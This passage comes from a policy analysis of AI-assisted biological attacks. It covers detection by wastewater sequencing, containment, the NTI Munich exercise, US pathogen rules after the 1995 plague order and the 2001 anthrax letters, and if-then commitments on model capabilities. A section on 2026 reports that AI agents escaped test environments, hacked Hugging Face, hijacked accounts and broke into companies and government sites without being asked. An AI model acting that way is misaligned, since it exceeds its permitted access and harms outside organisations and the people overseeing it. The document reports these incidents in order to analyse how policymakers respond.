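Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software then looks for anything unusual, so it doesn't need a list of known pathogens. The largest American effort is CASPER, a coalition of SecureBio and university laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), the coalition's preprint, covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. The national system that looks for known pathogens has about 1,500 sites. Lungfish (2026), another metagenomic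 sequencing project, reports a network of more than twenty wastewater sites, some of which may also belong to CASPER.

Viruses that infect people make up a tiny part of sewage. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which scientists could assign fewer than 0.6% of the genetic fragments to any virus, even after removing solids and bacteria. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. A laboratory therefore has to read a very large number of fragments to find a few from a new human virus.

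In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues measured how hard it is to detect 11 human viruses by sequencing wastewater. For each virus, they estimated the share of sequenced fragments that would come from it when 1% of the population is infected. The 1% level is a common point of comparison, and deeper sequencing can find a virus before it infects that many people.

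In a city of ten million, 1% is 100,000 people. An outbreak that starts with ten infections and doubles every four days reaches that number in about 53 days. If the share of viral fragments rises in proportion to infections, a laboratory that reads ten times as many fragments could find the virus when 0.1% of people are infected instead of 1%. That is only about 13 days earlier, because the outbreak grows tenfold in that time. Thirteen days could matter a great deal to doctors trying to contain the outbreak, but new rules usually take months.

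SecureBio has also greatly expanded its collection of nasal swabs, which could give a second source of early signals. The technology is improving, but no country should count on it yet. SecureBio writes in *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* that systems for sensitive, real-time monitoring of many known and unknown pathogens are still lacking.

### Containment, vaccines and new controls

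After a contagious release, governments have to contain the outbreak, obtain vaccines and treatments, and tighten controls against the next attack. The argument over whether to wait for a first attack concerns only the tightening of controls. A faster vaccine could save millions of lives, but that would not mean that rules written after the attack had come in time for the next one.

Containment means finding patients, isolating them and tracing their contacts, and it works best when there are few patients. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* modelled an outbreak in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of known patients, which requires an existing vaccine. The simulated outbreaks were larger when doctors took longer to diagnose the first case. Once people infected by the first patient had begun to infect others, the outbreaks ranged from 6 to 221 cases.

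A sudden ban on sensitive DNA orders or on asking AI models biology questions could delay vaccine development, because scientists designing a vaccine need synthetic DNA and may want help from the most capable models. Exempting trusted laboratories would solve much of this problem, but only if someone had already decided which laboratories to trust.

Tightening controls after a contagious attack can still be worth a great deal if imitators follow, or if the same attacker is free to try again. Suppose that an attack sets off the burst of imitation considered earlier, in which contagious releases happen at a rate of 0.5 a year for one year. Suppose too that a new control stops half of them, and that Righetti's averages hold, with a 20% chance of take-off and 2.5 million deaths when it happens. If the control takes effect after three months, it covers the remaining nine, and the expected number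 of deaths it prevents is

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 2,500,000 ≈ 94,000.

If it takes nine months, the figure falls to about 31,000. At the ordinary rate of one release every twenty years, the same control would prevent about 12,500 deaths a year. These figures are illustrative, and those for a burst may be too high, because restrictions imposed to slow the first outbreak would also slow a second. But they show why it would be wrong to give up on new rules once a pandemic had begun.

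The effect of a new control depends on what the next attacker needs. Stricter DNA screening would apply to everyone who orders DNA after it takes effect. Limits on an open-weight model would leave existing copies in use, and news of a successful attack could prompt others to look for them. If the main danger is that the original attacker will strike again, an arrest would probably achieve more than any new rule.

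### Whether a contagious first attack is always decisive

A contagious attack may not become a catastrophe, because the release can die out by luck, health workers can contain it, or the disease can turn out to be mild. South Korea contained its first COVID-19 outbreak without a national lockdown, although by then the virus was spreading in many other countries. Some advocates of early restriction therefore go too far when they treat any contagious attack as the catastrophe itself.

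The ideal warning would be an outbreak of perhaps a few hundred patients, large enough to alarm a government but small enough to stop. Chance alone rarely produces one, because an outbreak left to chance tends either to end after a few infections or to keep growing. In the simulations by Pekar and colleagues, no outbreak that died out by luck came close to that size. An outbreak that ended at a few hundred cases would therefore usually mean that people had found a growing epidemic and stopped it.

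The case for tightening controls only after a first attack depends on containment much more than its supporters usually acknowledge. Without good containment, a contagious first attack would probably be either too small to notice or too large to stop. Containment would be easier than it was for COVID-19 if the disease spread more slowly and had obvious symptoms, since health workers could find most patients before those patients infected others, and harder if it spread before people felt ill.

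Containment also has to succeed everywhere. If a disease has reached 13 countries and each has an 80% chance of stopping its own outbreak, the chance that all of them do is 0.8¹³, or about 5%. The real chance could be higher, because countries learn from one another and some would receive only a single case that died out by itself. It could be lower, because infected travellers would keep arriving from any country that failed.

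### The exercise in Munich

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference asked 14 senior leaders and experts to work through a fictional AI-assisted biological attack (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). In the scenario, an extremist group in the invented country of Ankovia poses as a biotechnology start-up, uses AI design tools to engineer a virus, and releases it.

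The participants received the story in three parts:

| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 13 countries have cases, and investigators suspect a deliberate release |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The WHO declares a pandemic emergency, and authorities identify the group |
| 14 August 2027 | about 857 million | about 60 million | Vaccination begins, and an international commission meets to recommend safeguards |

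Between the first two dates, cases double about every ten days, much more slowly than in early COVID-19. The outbreak still spreads faster than any institution in the story can respond. Authorities identify the attackers within four weeks of the first date, far sooner than in Oregon or Tokyo, but this does nothing to stop the virus. A year later, the commission, which the participants then played, begins its work on preventing another attack.

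The death toll came from the designers' assumptions and is not a forecast. They assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others at first, that public restrictions would cut this by 40% from day 30, and that one infected person in ten would need a ventilator to survive. They also assumed that no treatment or vaccine would prevent infection or cure the disease until day 400. Far fewer people would have died with an earlier vaccine or stricter restrictions.

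All the participants agreed that governments should act immediately on the risks from AI and biology. They thought ordinary regulation would probably be too slow and suggested borrowing from banking and cybersecurity, where rules adapt more quickly. They also warned against haste, since badly aimed restrictions could hinder useful research and create a false sense of security. Several wanted an international forum where countries could discuss, before an outbreak, what levels of danger would trigger immediate intervention.

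The NTI exercise is useful evidence of what experienced people think governments can do, but weak evidence that waiting would fail. NTI chose the participants, who included its own chief executive and two senior staff from a company that sells synthetic DNA. In its scenario, the first attack had already become a pandemic, so nobody had to decide what to do after a failed release or an attack that killed twenty people and then stopped.

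## What governments and companies do after a limited attack

The United States has twice tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens after an event that hurt few people or none. In 1995 a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail order, and in 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax. AI played no part in either event, but the two cases are the best available evidence on whether lawmakers respond to a small incident, how long they take, and whether the new rules cover what the next attacker would use. A series of hacking incidents in 2026 gives some early evidence on how the AI industry and its regulators respond to limited harm.

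### Plague by mail order

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland supplier of microorganisms. Harris inspected wells and tanks for a testing company, which said he was certified only to test drinking water. The vials cost $300, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. A telephone operator at the supplier became suspicious, and the authorities soon found the vials in Harris's glove compartment. At his house they found rifles, blasting caps and white separatist literature.

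Harris said he was researching a book on germ warfare, and tests showed that the samples had lost much of their potency. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that prosecutors then found that no federal law restricted possession of plague bacteria. They could charge him only with fraud, for claiming that the bacteria were for his employer. He pleaded guilty and received 18 months' probation.

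In 1996, although nobody had fallen ill or proved a plot, Congress told the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and regulate their transfer. Until then, people who transferred dangerous pathogens within the country had faced no licensing, registration or safety requirements, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us*. The transfer rule took effect on 15 April 1997, about 23 months after Harris's arrest, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, an official history.

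Harris's order killed no one and still led to a binding rule, which gives some support to people who want to wait before tightening controls. But the order might not have produced a law by itself, because Congress put the requirement in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, a broad law it passed a year after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people.

The rule also fitted his case very closely, covering little beyond shipments of the listed agents. A specialist quoted in *Clinical specimens exempt from CDC regs*, a report on the draft rule, said that "if it's not listed it's not covered". Congress extended the rules to possessing and using these agents only after the anthrax letters. Other countries had no obligation to follow, although an international federation urged the world's 450 collections of microorganisms to keep track of dangerous microbes voluntarily.

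The authorities arrested Harris again in Las Vegas in February 1998, this time over what the FBI thought was deadly anthrax. It turned out to be harmless vaccine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998).

### The anthrax letters

The first known anthrax letters, to NBC News and the New York Post, were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. The first victim fell ill on 22 September. Doctors did not confirm a case until 4 October, 16 days after the postmark, when tests showed that Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, had inhaled anthrax. He died the next day.

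By then nine people were ill, including Stevens, according to the case dates in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002). Seven had the skin form of the disease, which is much less deadly and easier to mistake for an ordinary infection, and these milder cases were recognized only after a severe one.

The attacker posted more letters, to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, between 6 and 9 October. By then the public had known about the anthrax for only two to five days, too little time for any legislature to change the law. At least eight of the 22 cases followed the second mailing.

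Recognition did help the people closest to the letter. Daschle's staff opened theirs on 15 October, realised what it might be, and quickly received antibiotics. None of the 22 patients worked in his office. But the same letter had passed through the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington three days earlier. Four postal workers from the Washington area fell ill on 16 October, and two of them later died. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* describes how federal health officials visited the centre on 20 October, after a worker went to hospital with suspected anthrax. The postal service closed it the next day. Officials had concentrated on where the letter was opened and overlooked the people who had handled it on the way.

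In all, five people died. Another ten thousand took antibiotics as a precaution, and the Brentwood centre did not reopen until December 2003.

In October 2001, before investigators knew who had sent the anthrax letters, Congress restricted access to select agents as part of the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad law against terrorism. In June 2002, it passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which required rules on possessing, using and transferring these agents. The new rules took effect on 7 February 2003, 16 months after the first diagnosis. Officials amended them that November to allow provisional approval of laboratories and staff, and published the final version in March 2005, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005).

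Finding a suspect took much longer. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that the investigation took more than 600,000 hours of work and over 10,000 interviews. In August 2002, investigators' interest in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, became widely known, but they later ruled him out. By 2007, genetic tests had traced the anthrax to a single flask at that laboratory, which the scientist Bruce Ivins had created and maintained. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence against him. The FBI and the department named him publicly that August, nearly seven years after the first diagnosis.

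If the department is right, the anthrax came from a government scientist who had authorised access to it. Before anyone knew this, Congress had passed two laws that made it harder for outsiders to obtain dangerous agents. That was worth doing, but it would not necessarily have stopped a trusted insider. President Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009, five months after the FBI named Ivins. Stricter physical and computer security for the most dangerous agents followed in October 2012, eleven years after the letters.

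### Whether the response created new risks

Some critics argue that the response to the anthrax letters also increased the danger. The government funded much more research on defences against anthrax and similar agents, which gave more people access to these agents and the skills to work with them. If the letters came from a defence laboratory, building more of these laboratories could increase the number of people able to carry out a similar attack.

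Growth since before the attacks is hard to measure, because laboratories did not then have to register merely for possessing an agent. But the objection makes sense arithmetically. If new rules halve the chance that any one person misuses an agent, and the number of people with access doubles, the total risk stays the same. If the number triples, the risk rises by half. However, the research can also produce vaccines and treatments, and registration lets the government know who holds which agents.

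In its account of Ivins's motive, the department concluded that his life's work had appeared destined for failure "absent an unexpected event". An attacker with that motive may want the government to respond with more money and attention for his field. A similar problem could arise with AI if governments responded to an attack by paying many more people to build and test models with dangerous biological abilities. Testing these models is useful, but every additional team with an unrestricted model is another possible source of a leak.

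### How the AI industry reacted in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed one such hack on 5 August, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*.

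These incidents are a reasonable test of how the industry reacts to limited harm. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 26 September, a day after revealing that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, OpenAI said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. No law required these steps, and delaying a finished product is expensive.

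However, the companies had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI has acknowledged that "some early signals" should have prompted a faster response. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it had much better records of their actions than it would have of someone using a downloaded model.

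Companies were also slow to disclose incidents. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that an agent had entered a government health-statistics site in June. If companies take months to disclose incidents that could serve as warnings, governments have less time to act on them.

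### What became binding

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, including for biological risks, and to have internal teams, outside auditors and a board committee check their controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

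Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and that Trump described it as "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Three federal agencies then published more voluntary guidance on 16 October, recommending ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, called on companies to disclose incidents immediately, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation under existing consumer law. Most of the activity consisted of proposals, investigations and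 lawsuits, though Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* calls the reaction a "policy and regulatory whirlwind".

Several of the most important binding rules now in place predate the incidents. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach became public. From 1 January 2027, the law requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). California has required such reports within 15 days since January 2026. In Europe, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach was reportable under existing law but that future incidents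 may not be.

The incidents have probably made officials more willing to enforce these laws. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But the RAISE Act's deadline for reporting an incident starts to run only when a company determines that one has happened, or learns facts that reasonably suggest one. A company may never learn such facts if its open-weight model helps someone who runs it privately.

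Congress has moved more slowly than the companies. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, two members introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to suspend or shut them down. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, which dates from June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits and let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend a model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the act at the end of November and that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

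| Warning | Harm | Main federal response | Time until the main rules took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's arrest, May 1995 | None | Rules on transferring listed agents | 23 months |
| First anthrax diagnosis, October 2001 | 22 cases, 5 deaths | Rules on possessing, using and transferring listed agents | 16 months |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | Hacked systems, no known deaths | Voluntary accord and guidance; bills pending | No comparable law by 1 December 2026 |

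The 2026 incidents have not yet led to a federal law, but they still could. Four months after the first anthrax diagnosis, Congress had not yet passed its 2002 act either. Politics may also have shifted. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Democrats, who won both chambers, will probably push for AI safety legislation, but a Republican president can veto it.

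A biological attack that killed people might get a stronger response than hacked computers did. But in the hacking cases, the companies quickly knew that their own models were responsible, which could be very hard to establish after a biological attack.

### What later controls can reach

A company can restrict a hosted model within days, but a user it refuses can try another company's model. Limits therefore have much more effect when all the leading companies adopt them than when only one does.

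A hurried restriction can also hinder people defending against an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July breach, it turned to a Chinese model because the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models got in the way. Doctors and vaccine researchers could have the same trouble during an outbreak.

Controls on suppliers take longer because they depend on many businesses. Regulators have to decide which goods and customers the rules cover, inspect suppliers and punish violations. A national rule also doesn't bind foreign suppliers unless their governments cooperate. Supplier controls are still worth the effort. An alert employee at a supplier caught Harris before any federal rule on transfers existed, and a rule can make that kind of check routine.

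Neither kind of control affects weights that people have already downloaded, and the model's developer may be in another country. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free-to-download model that roughly matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model, four months after OpenAI had previewed it. Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, warns in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that a later model of this kind could help ordinary people make biological weapons. American safety rules would have little influence over its developer.

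He concedes that the danger may be smaller than he fears, since few people want to carry out such an attack and getting laboratory materials could be the harder obstacle. Stopping later releases would still have some value. A model on a private computer does not improve by itself, so a ban that held would limit future attackers to models already in circulation. The ban would have to hold in every country able to train a better model.

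### One attack, planned with each kind of model

Suppose a man tries to poison several people with a toxin but fails, and the police arrest him within days. They find that he used a hosted model to plan the attack. The company that runs the model confirms this from its records, looks for other accounts with similar conversations, and tightens its filters. Other companies copy the change, and within two weeks of the attack every major hosted model has the new limits.

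Suppose instead he had used an open-weight model on his own laptop. The police find the same conversation, because he forgot to delete it. The developer can take down the download page, but it has no conversations to search and cannot change the copies other people hold. Legislators can still tighten the rules for suppliers.

A rough calculation illustrates how the timing of controls affects later attacks. Suppose one imitator a month starts planning a similar attack, or 36 over three years. Assume also that limits on hosted models take effect after two weeks and stop half of the imitators who would use those models. Supplier rules take effect after 16 months, as they did after the anthrax letters, and stop half of the remaining imitators.

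If all the imitators rely on hosted models, about 13 get past the controls. On average, 0.5 start before any new limit exists and so get through. Another 15.5 start while only the model limits apply, and half of them, or 7.75, get through. The other 20 start after the supplier rules take effect and face both barriers, so a quarter of them, or 5, get through.

If all 36 use open-weight models, the new filters make no difference. The 16 that start before the supplier rules take effect get through, as do half of the other 20, for a total of 26.

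| Source of the imitators' help | Imitators who get past the controls, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Hosted models for all three years | About 13 |
| Hosted models for one year, then an equally good open-weight model | About 20 |
| Open-weight models for all three years | 26 |

The middle row is perhaps the most realistic. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If an equally capable open-weight model appears a year after the attack, imitators can switch to it and avoid the new filters. Restricting hosted models may therefore work well at first but lose much of its effect later.

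An imitator who got past these controls might still fail, and the figures for how many people each control stops are guesses. The delay in supplier rules matters whatever those figures are. If the rules took effect after 3 months instead of 16, the number of imitators getting through with open-weight models would fall from 26 to about 20.

### Whether a small attack would bring strong action

People who expect a small attack to bring strong action can point to both American cases. Congress regulated pathogen transfers after an incident with no victims. It also passed two laws within nine months of an attack that killed five people, without knowing who was responsible.

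But each time, a much deadlier conventional attack had already moved Congress to act against terrorism. The 1996 law followed the Oklahoma City bombing, and the first anthrax law came weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. A small biological attack in a year without another major attack might get less attention. It also matters which businesses the rules affect. The old rules mainly burdened laboratories and their suppliers, whereas limits on AI models would affect some of the world's most valuable companies and everyone who builds products on their models.

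After a biological attack, AI developers could dispute the cause, or argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere. After the 2026 incidents, critics blamed poor security at the companies, while some of the companies' own statements emphasised what the models had done. The German media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow News that OpenAI's account implied "it's not us to blame, it's the model". The remedy depends on the explanation, because careless testing calls for better test security, while a dangerous model may call for limits on the model itself. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also warned that companies could use safety fears to obtain rules that keep competitors out.

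Governments may also hesitate because they compete with one another. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, and the stated purpose of its Super Intelligence Force is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". A country that restricts its own open-weight models accepts the disadvantages alone, while its residents can still download models made elsewhere. Adler thinks this is a reason for countries to agree on limits together, as they did when they banned chemical weapons. A limited attack could make such an agreement easier to reach, but only if rival governments agreed on what had happened.

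Even a strong response may address only the kind of attack that has just happened. The United States regulated shipments of dangerous pathogens after Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail, and regulated possession after the anthrax letters. Together, the two rounds of rules produced a much broader system than either would have alone, which is how governments should learn from small harms. But this took 17 years, from Harris's order to the security rules of 2012, and nobody caused an epidemic during that time.

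Some of the bills prompted by the 2026 incidents have the same narrow focus. Two would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, but wouldn't address someone asking a model for help with a virus. The FRONTIER Act is broader. Its emergency powers could let the government act against a hosted model without waiting for a new law, but only after the commerce secretary finds that a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A crude toxin attack that injured two people might not meet that test.

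## Measures that do not wait for a first attack

An emergency power that requires proof of imminent catastrophe may be used too late. Other measures available to governments and companies differ mainly in what triggers them. Some take effect after an attack, and others when a test finds that a model has a dangerous ability. Synthesis screening and the July 2026 limits on high-risk research apply whether or not either has happened.

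By a rough calculation, a control lowers the risk of an epidemic much more if it is in force from the beginning than if governments impose it only after a warning. The calculation is based on Righetti's estimate of a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help, and on a hypothetical control that stops half of all contagious releases. Without the control, the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is about 10%. With the control in force from the beginning, it is about 5%. If governments wait for a warning, people recognise half of the failed releases, and there are no smaller attacks to learn from, the chance is about 9.5%, because ten years would probably pass without any recognised warning.

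Waiting does better when small attacks are common. If there are five small attacks for every contagious release, and eight in ten of them lead to a control, the figure falls to about 7%. These figures assume that the control takes effect at once, which favours waiting. On the other hand, a control imposed from the start is a burden in all ten years, and nine times out of ten there would have been no epidemic even without it.

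### How an if-then commitment works

Developers could tighten safeguards based on tests of what a model can do, without waiting for an attack. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it further.

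Karnofsky's main example is expert advice on weapons. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a large scale, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser might greatly increase their number. The developer therefore defines a "tripwire", the ability that triggers the safeguards. Here the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person, through conversation, enough guidance to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon.

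Next, the developer needs a way to test for that ability. In the ideal experiment, people without relevant expertise would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without it. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers can use a harmless substitute, as they did in the Boston laboratory trial, but this is slow and expensive. Karnofsky also describes experiments in which a human expert answers participants' questions in writing, playing the part of a future model. Researchers could see where expert help matters most and turn those conversations into quick automated tests. Most tests in use when he wrote were simpler still, consisting of biology or chemistry questions for the model to answer.

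These tests are deliberately easier than the real task. If a model does badly on them, it would probably make a poor weapons adviser and the developer can continue, but a model that does well may or may not be dangerous. A commitment can allow for this uncertainty by including a buffer, so that the safeguards start when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

Once the safeguards apply, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A team of testers, possibly from outside the company, checks the first requirement by trying to get past the protections, and the developer accepts the protections only if the team fails. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release or keep the model.

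The second requirement rules out publishing the weights of any model that has reached the tripwire. For open-weight models, an if-then commitment is therefore a form of prior restraint, but it begins only when there is evidence of danger, so ITIF could support it. People who think the danger is near and people who think it will never come can also agree on the commitment, because the second group expects it to require little more than the tests.

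Waiting succeeds only if five conditions hold, and a capability test removes the need for three of them. It doesn't require a limited attack to happen, anyone to notice it, or investigators to find out that a model helped. But someone still has to act on the result, and the safeguards still have to cover whatever model an attacker would use.

### How the promises have held up

Anthropic had to apply its commitment in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of this kind. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, safeguards at this level include strong measures against misuse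 and enough security to keep non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

This is how a buffer is meant to work, and no one had to be hurt first. The precaution may have been early, since models from around that time gave beginners no clear advantage in the later Boston trial. If it was a false alarm, the mistake was fairly easy to correct, because a company can loosen the filters on a hosted model. Anthropic could not have waited for the trial's results, which came out in 2026.

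The uncertainty over Opus 4 is typical. A model may score badly in one test and then do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. It may also score well because it has memorised answers from the internet. People who dislike a result can therefore usually find a technical reason to doubt it. Many of those arguing over a result also work for the developer, which loses money if it delays a release. Testing by government institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, reduces this conflict of interest but cannot make an ambiguous result clear.

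Companies can also change their risk ratings and their promises. OpenAI lowered its high-risk rating of GPT-5 within months. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to pause development and deployment if necessary to keep its other commitments. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that general promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

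A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may leave the world no safer if less careful companies carry on. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when competitors are close behind, which is when a company is under the most pressure to continue. The safeguards on Opus 4 let Anthropic keep selling the model, whereas a pause would have been a much greater sacrifice. The record so far suggests that companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises when they give up little by doing so. Still, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training after the hacking incidents of 2026, so a company may do more than its policy requires.

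Many developers have made no comparable promise. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by a summit in early 2025. Google DeepMind's framework, though, listed dangerous abilities and possible safeguards but did not specify which safeguards each ability required.

If one developer withholds a model because of a test result and another publishes an equally capable one, an attacker can use the published one. Karnofsky saw the voluntary promises partly as a trial run for regulation, which could bind every developer in a country but not developers elsewhere.

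### Watching and restricting biological data

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, applied similar reasoning to biological design tools. It favoured watching for stated indicators, such as new biological datasets, before restricting the tools. If a worrying dataset appeared, the government would reassess the risk and decide whether to act.

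Data are a sensible indicator because these tools learn from examples. A tool cannot learn which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily unless somebody has collected reliable measurements of many viruses. Collecting them takes laboratories, money and time, so officials who watch the right projects could get a warning before anyone trains the tool. Meanwhile, scientists could keep using existing tools for vaccines and medicines.

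Publishing a dataset can be as hard to reverse as publishing a model's weights. If officials learn of a dataset only when it appears online, other people may already have copies. To learn of it earlier, officials would have to watch grant applications and experiments in progress, and they might still miss privately funded work. Datasets are also a poor indicator of the danger in Righetti's main scenario, in which a chatbot helps someone rebuild a virus that scientists have already described.

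A proposal from February 2026 would restrict access to the riskiest pathogen data before anyone misuses it, and leave other biological data open. The data's holders could lift the restriction later if the danger proved small. It would work best for data that scientists have yet to collect or publish, since people will have copied what is already online. The restriction would mainly burden researchers who study the most dangerous pathogens, some of whom are developing vaccines against them. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies for access, and scientists in poorer countries or at little-known institutions could find it hard to get.

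Developers of open-weight models could also leave virology out of the training data. This probably has the least downside for small models, which people often use for narrow tasks such as mathematics and coding. Biologists would get a less useful model, but most users might not notice. Filtering and data restrictions work better together, because missing knowledge is harder to add back when the data are not freely available.

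### Whether to publish the most capable weights

The main argument for withholding the weights of the most capable models is that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing it. If the developer withholds a model that turns out to be safe, it can still publish the weights a year later, and the world has lost a year of use. Even someone who thinks the danger unlikely therefore has a reason to wait for better evidence, such as the follow-up to the Boston trial.

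Righetti's estimates can be used to gauge how many deaths a delay could prevent. In his scenario, AI help adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. At an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 22,500 expected deaths a year. Withholding a model would prevent about that many deaths on average if it kept this help from attackers for a year, or about 1,900 if another developer published an equally capable model after a month.

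The objection that withholding a model achieves little if others publish is partly right. It is strongest when one developer withholds a model while several others are about to release similar ones. It is weaker when the leading developers agree to withhold, or when the one holding back is an open-weight developer well ahead of the rest.

Withholding weights would also stop some research, because outside researchers need them to examine a model's internal workings or to retrain it and see what changes. Defenders may need them too, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 breach. It is hard to say how much work would stop. Many safety researchers seem to use small open models, so limiting only the largest ones would leave much of their work unaffected until small models also became dangerous. Companies could also give vetted outsiders fuller access to unpublished models, but the companies would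 then choose who examines their models.

The objection about power is harder to answer. If a few companies hold all the strongest models, they decide who may use them and on what terms, and governments can put pressure on them. This problem arises even if no attack ever comes. A rule aimed only at models with dangerous biological abilities could still have broad effects, because the same model may also be the best available for coding, medicine and education. Unless the developer can produce a version without the dangerous abilities, withholding the model also withholds its other uses.

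A less familiar argument for openness comes from people whose main fear is that advanced AI will escape human control. In one such argument from 2025, publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year on average, with none in most years. Much of that average comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, and the estimate is based on a COVID-19 death toll of about 30 million. An extra 0.1% chance each year of that many deaths works out to an average of 30,000 deaths a year. The estimate used a somewhat higher chance, and also included worse outcomes and early attacks that inspire others.

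At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would be an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Open release would have to raise the world's output by roughly 0.1% to 1% to offset that loss through ordinary economic benefits, which is unlikely according to the estimate. Taken alone, this is a strong case against publishing.

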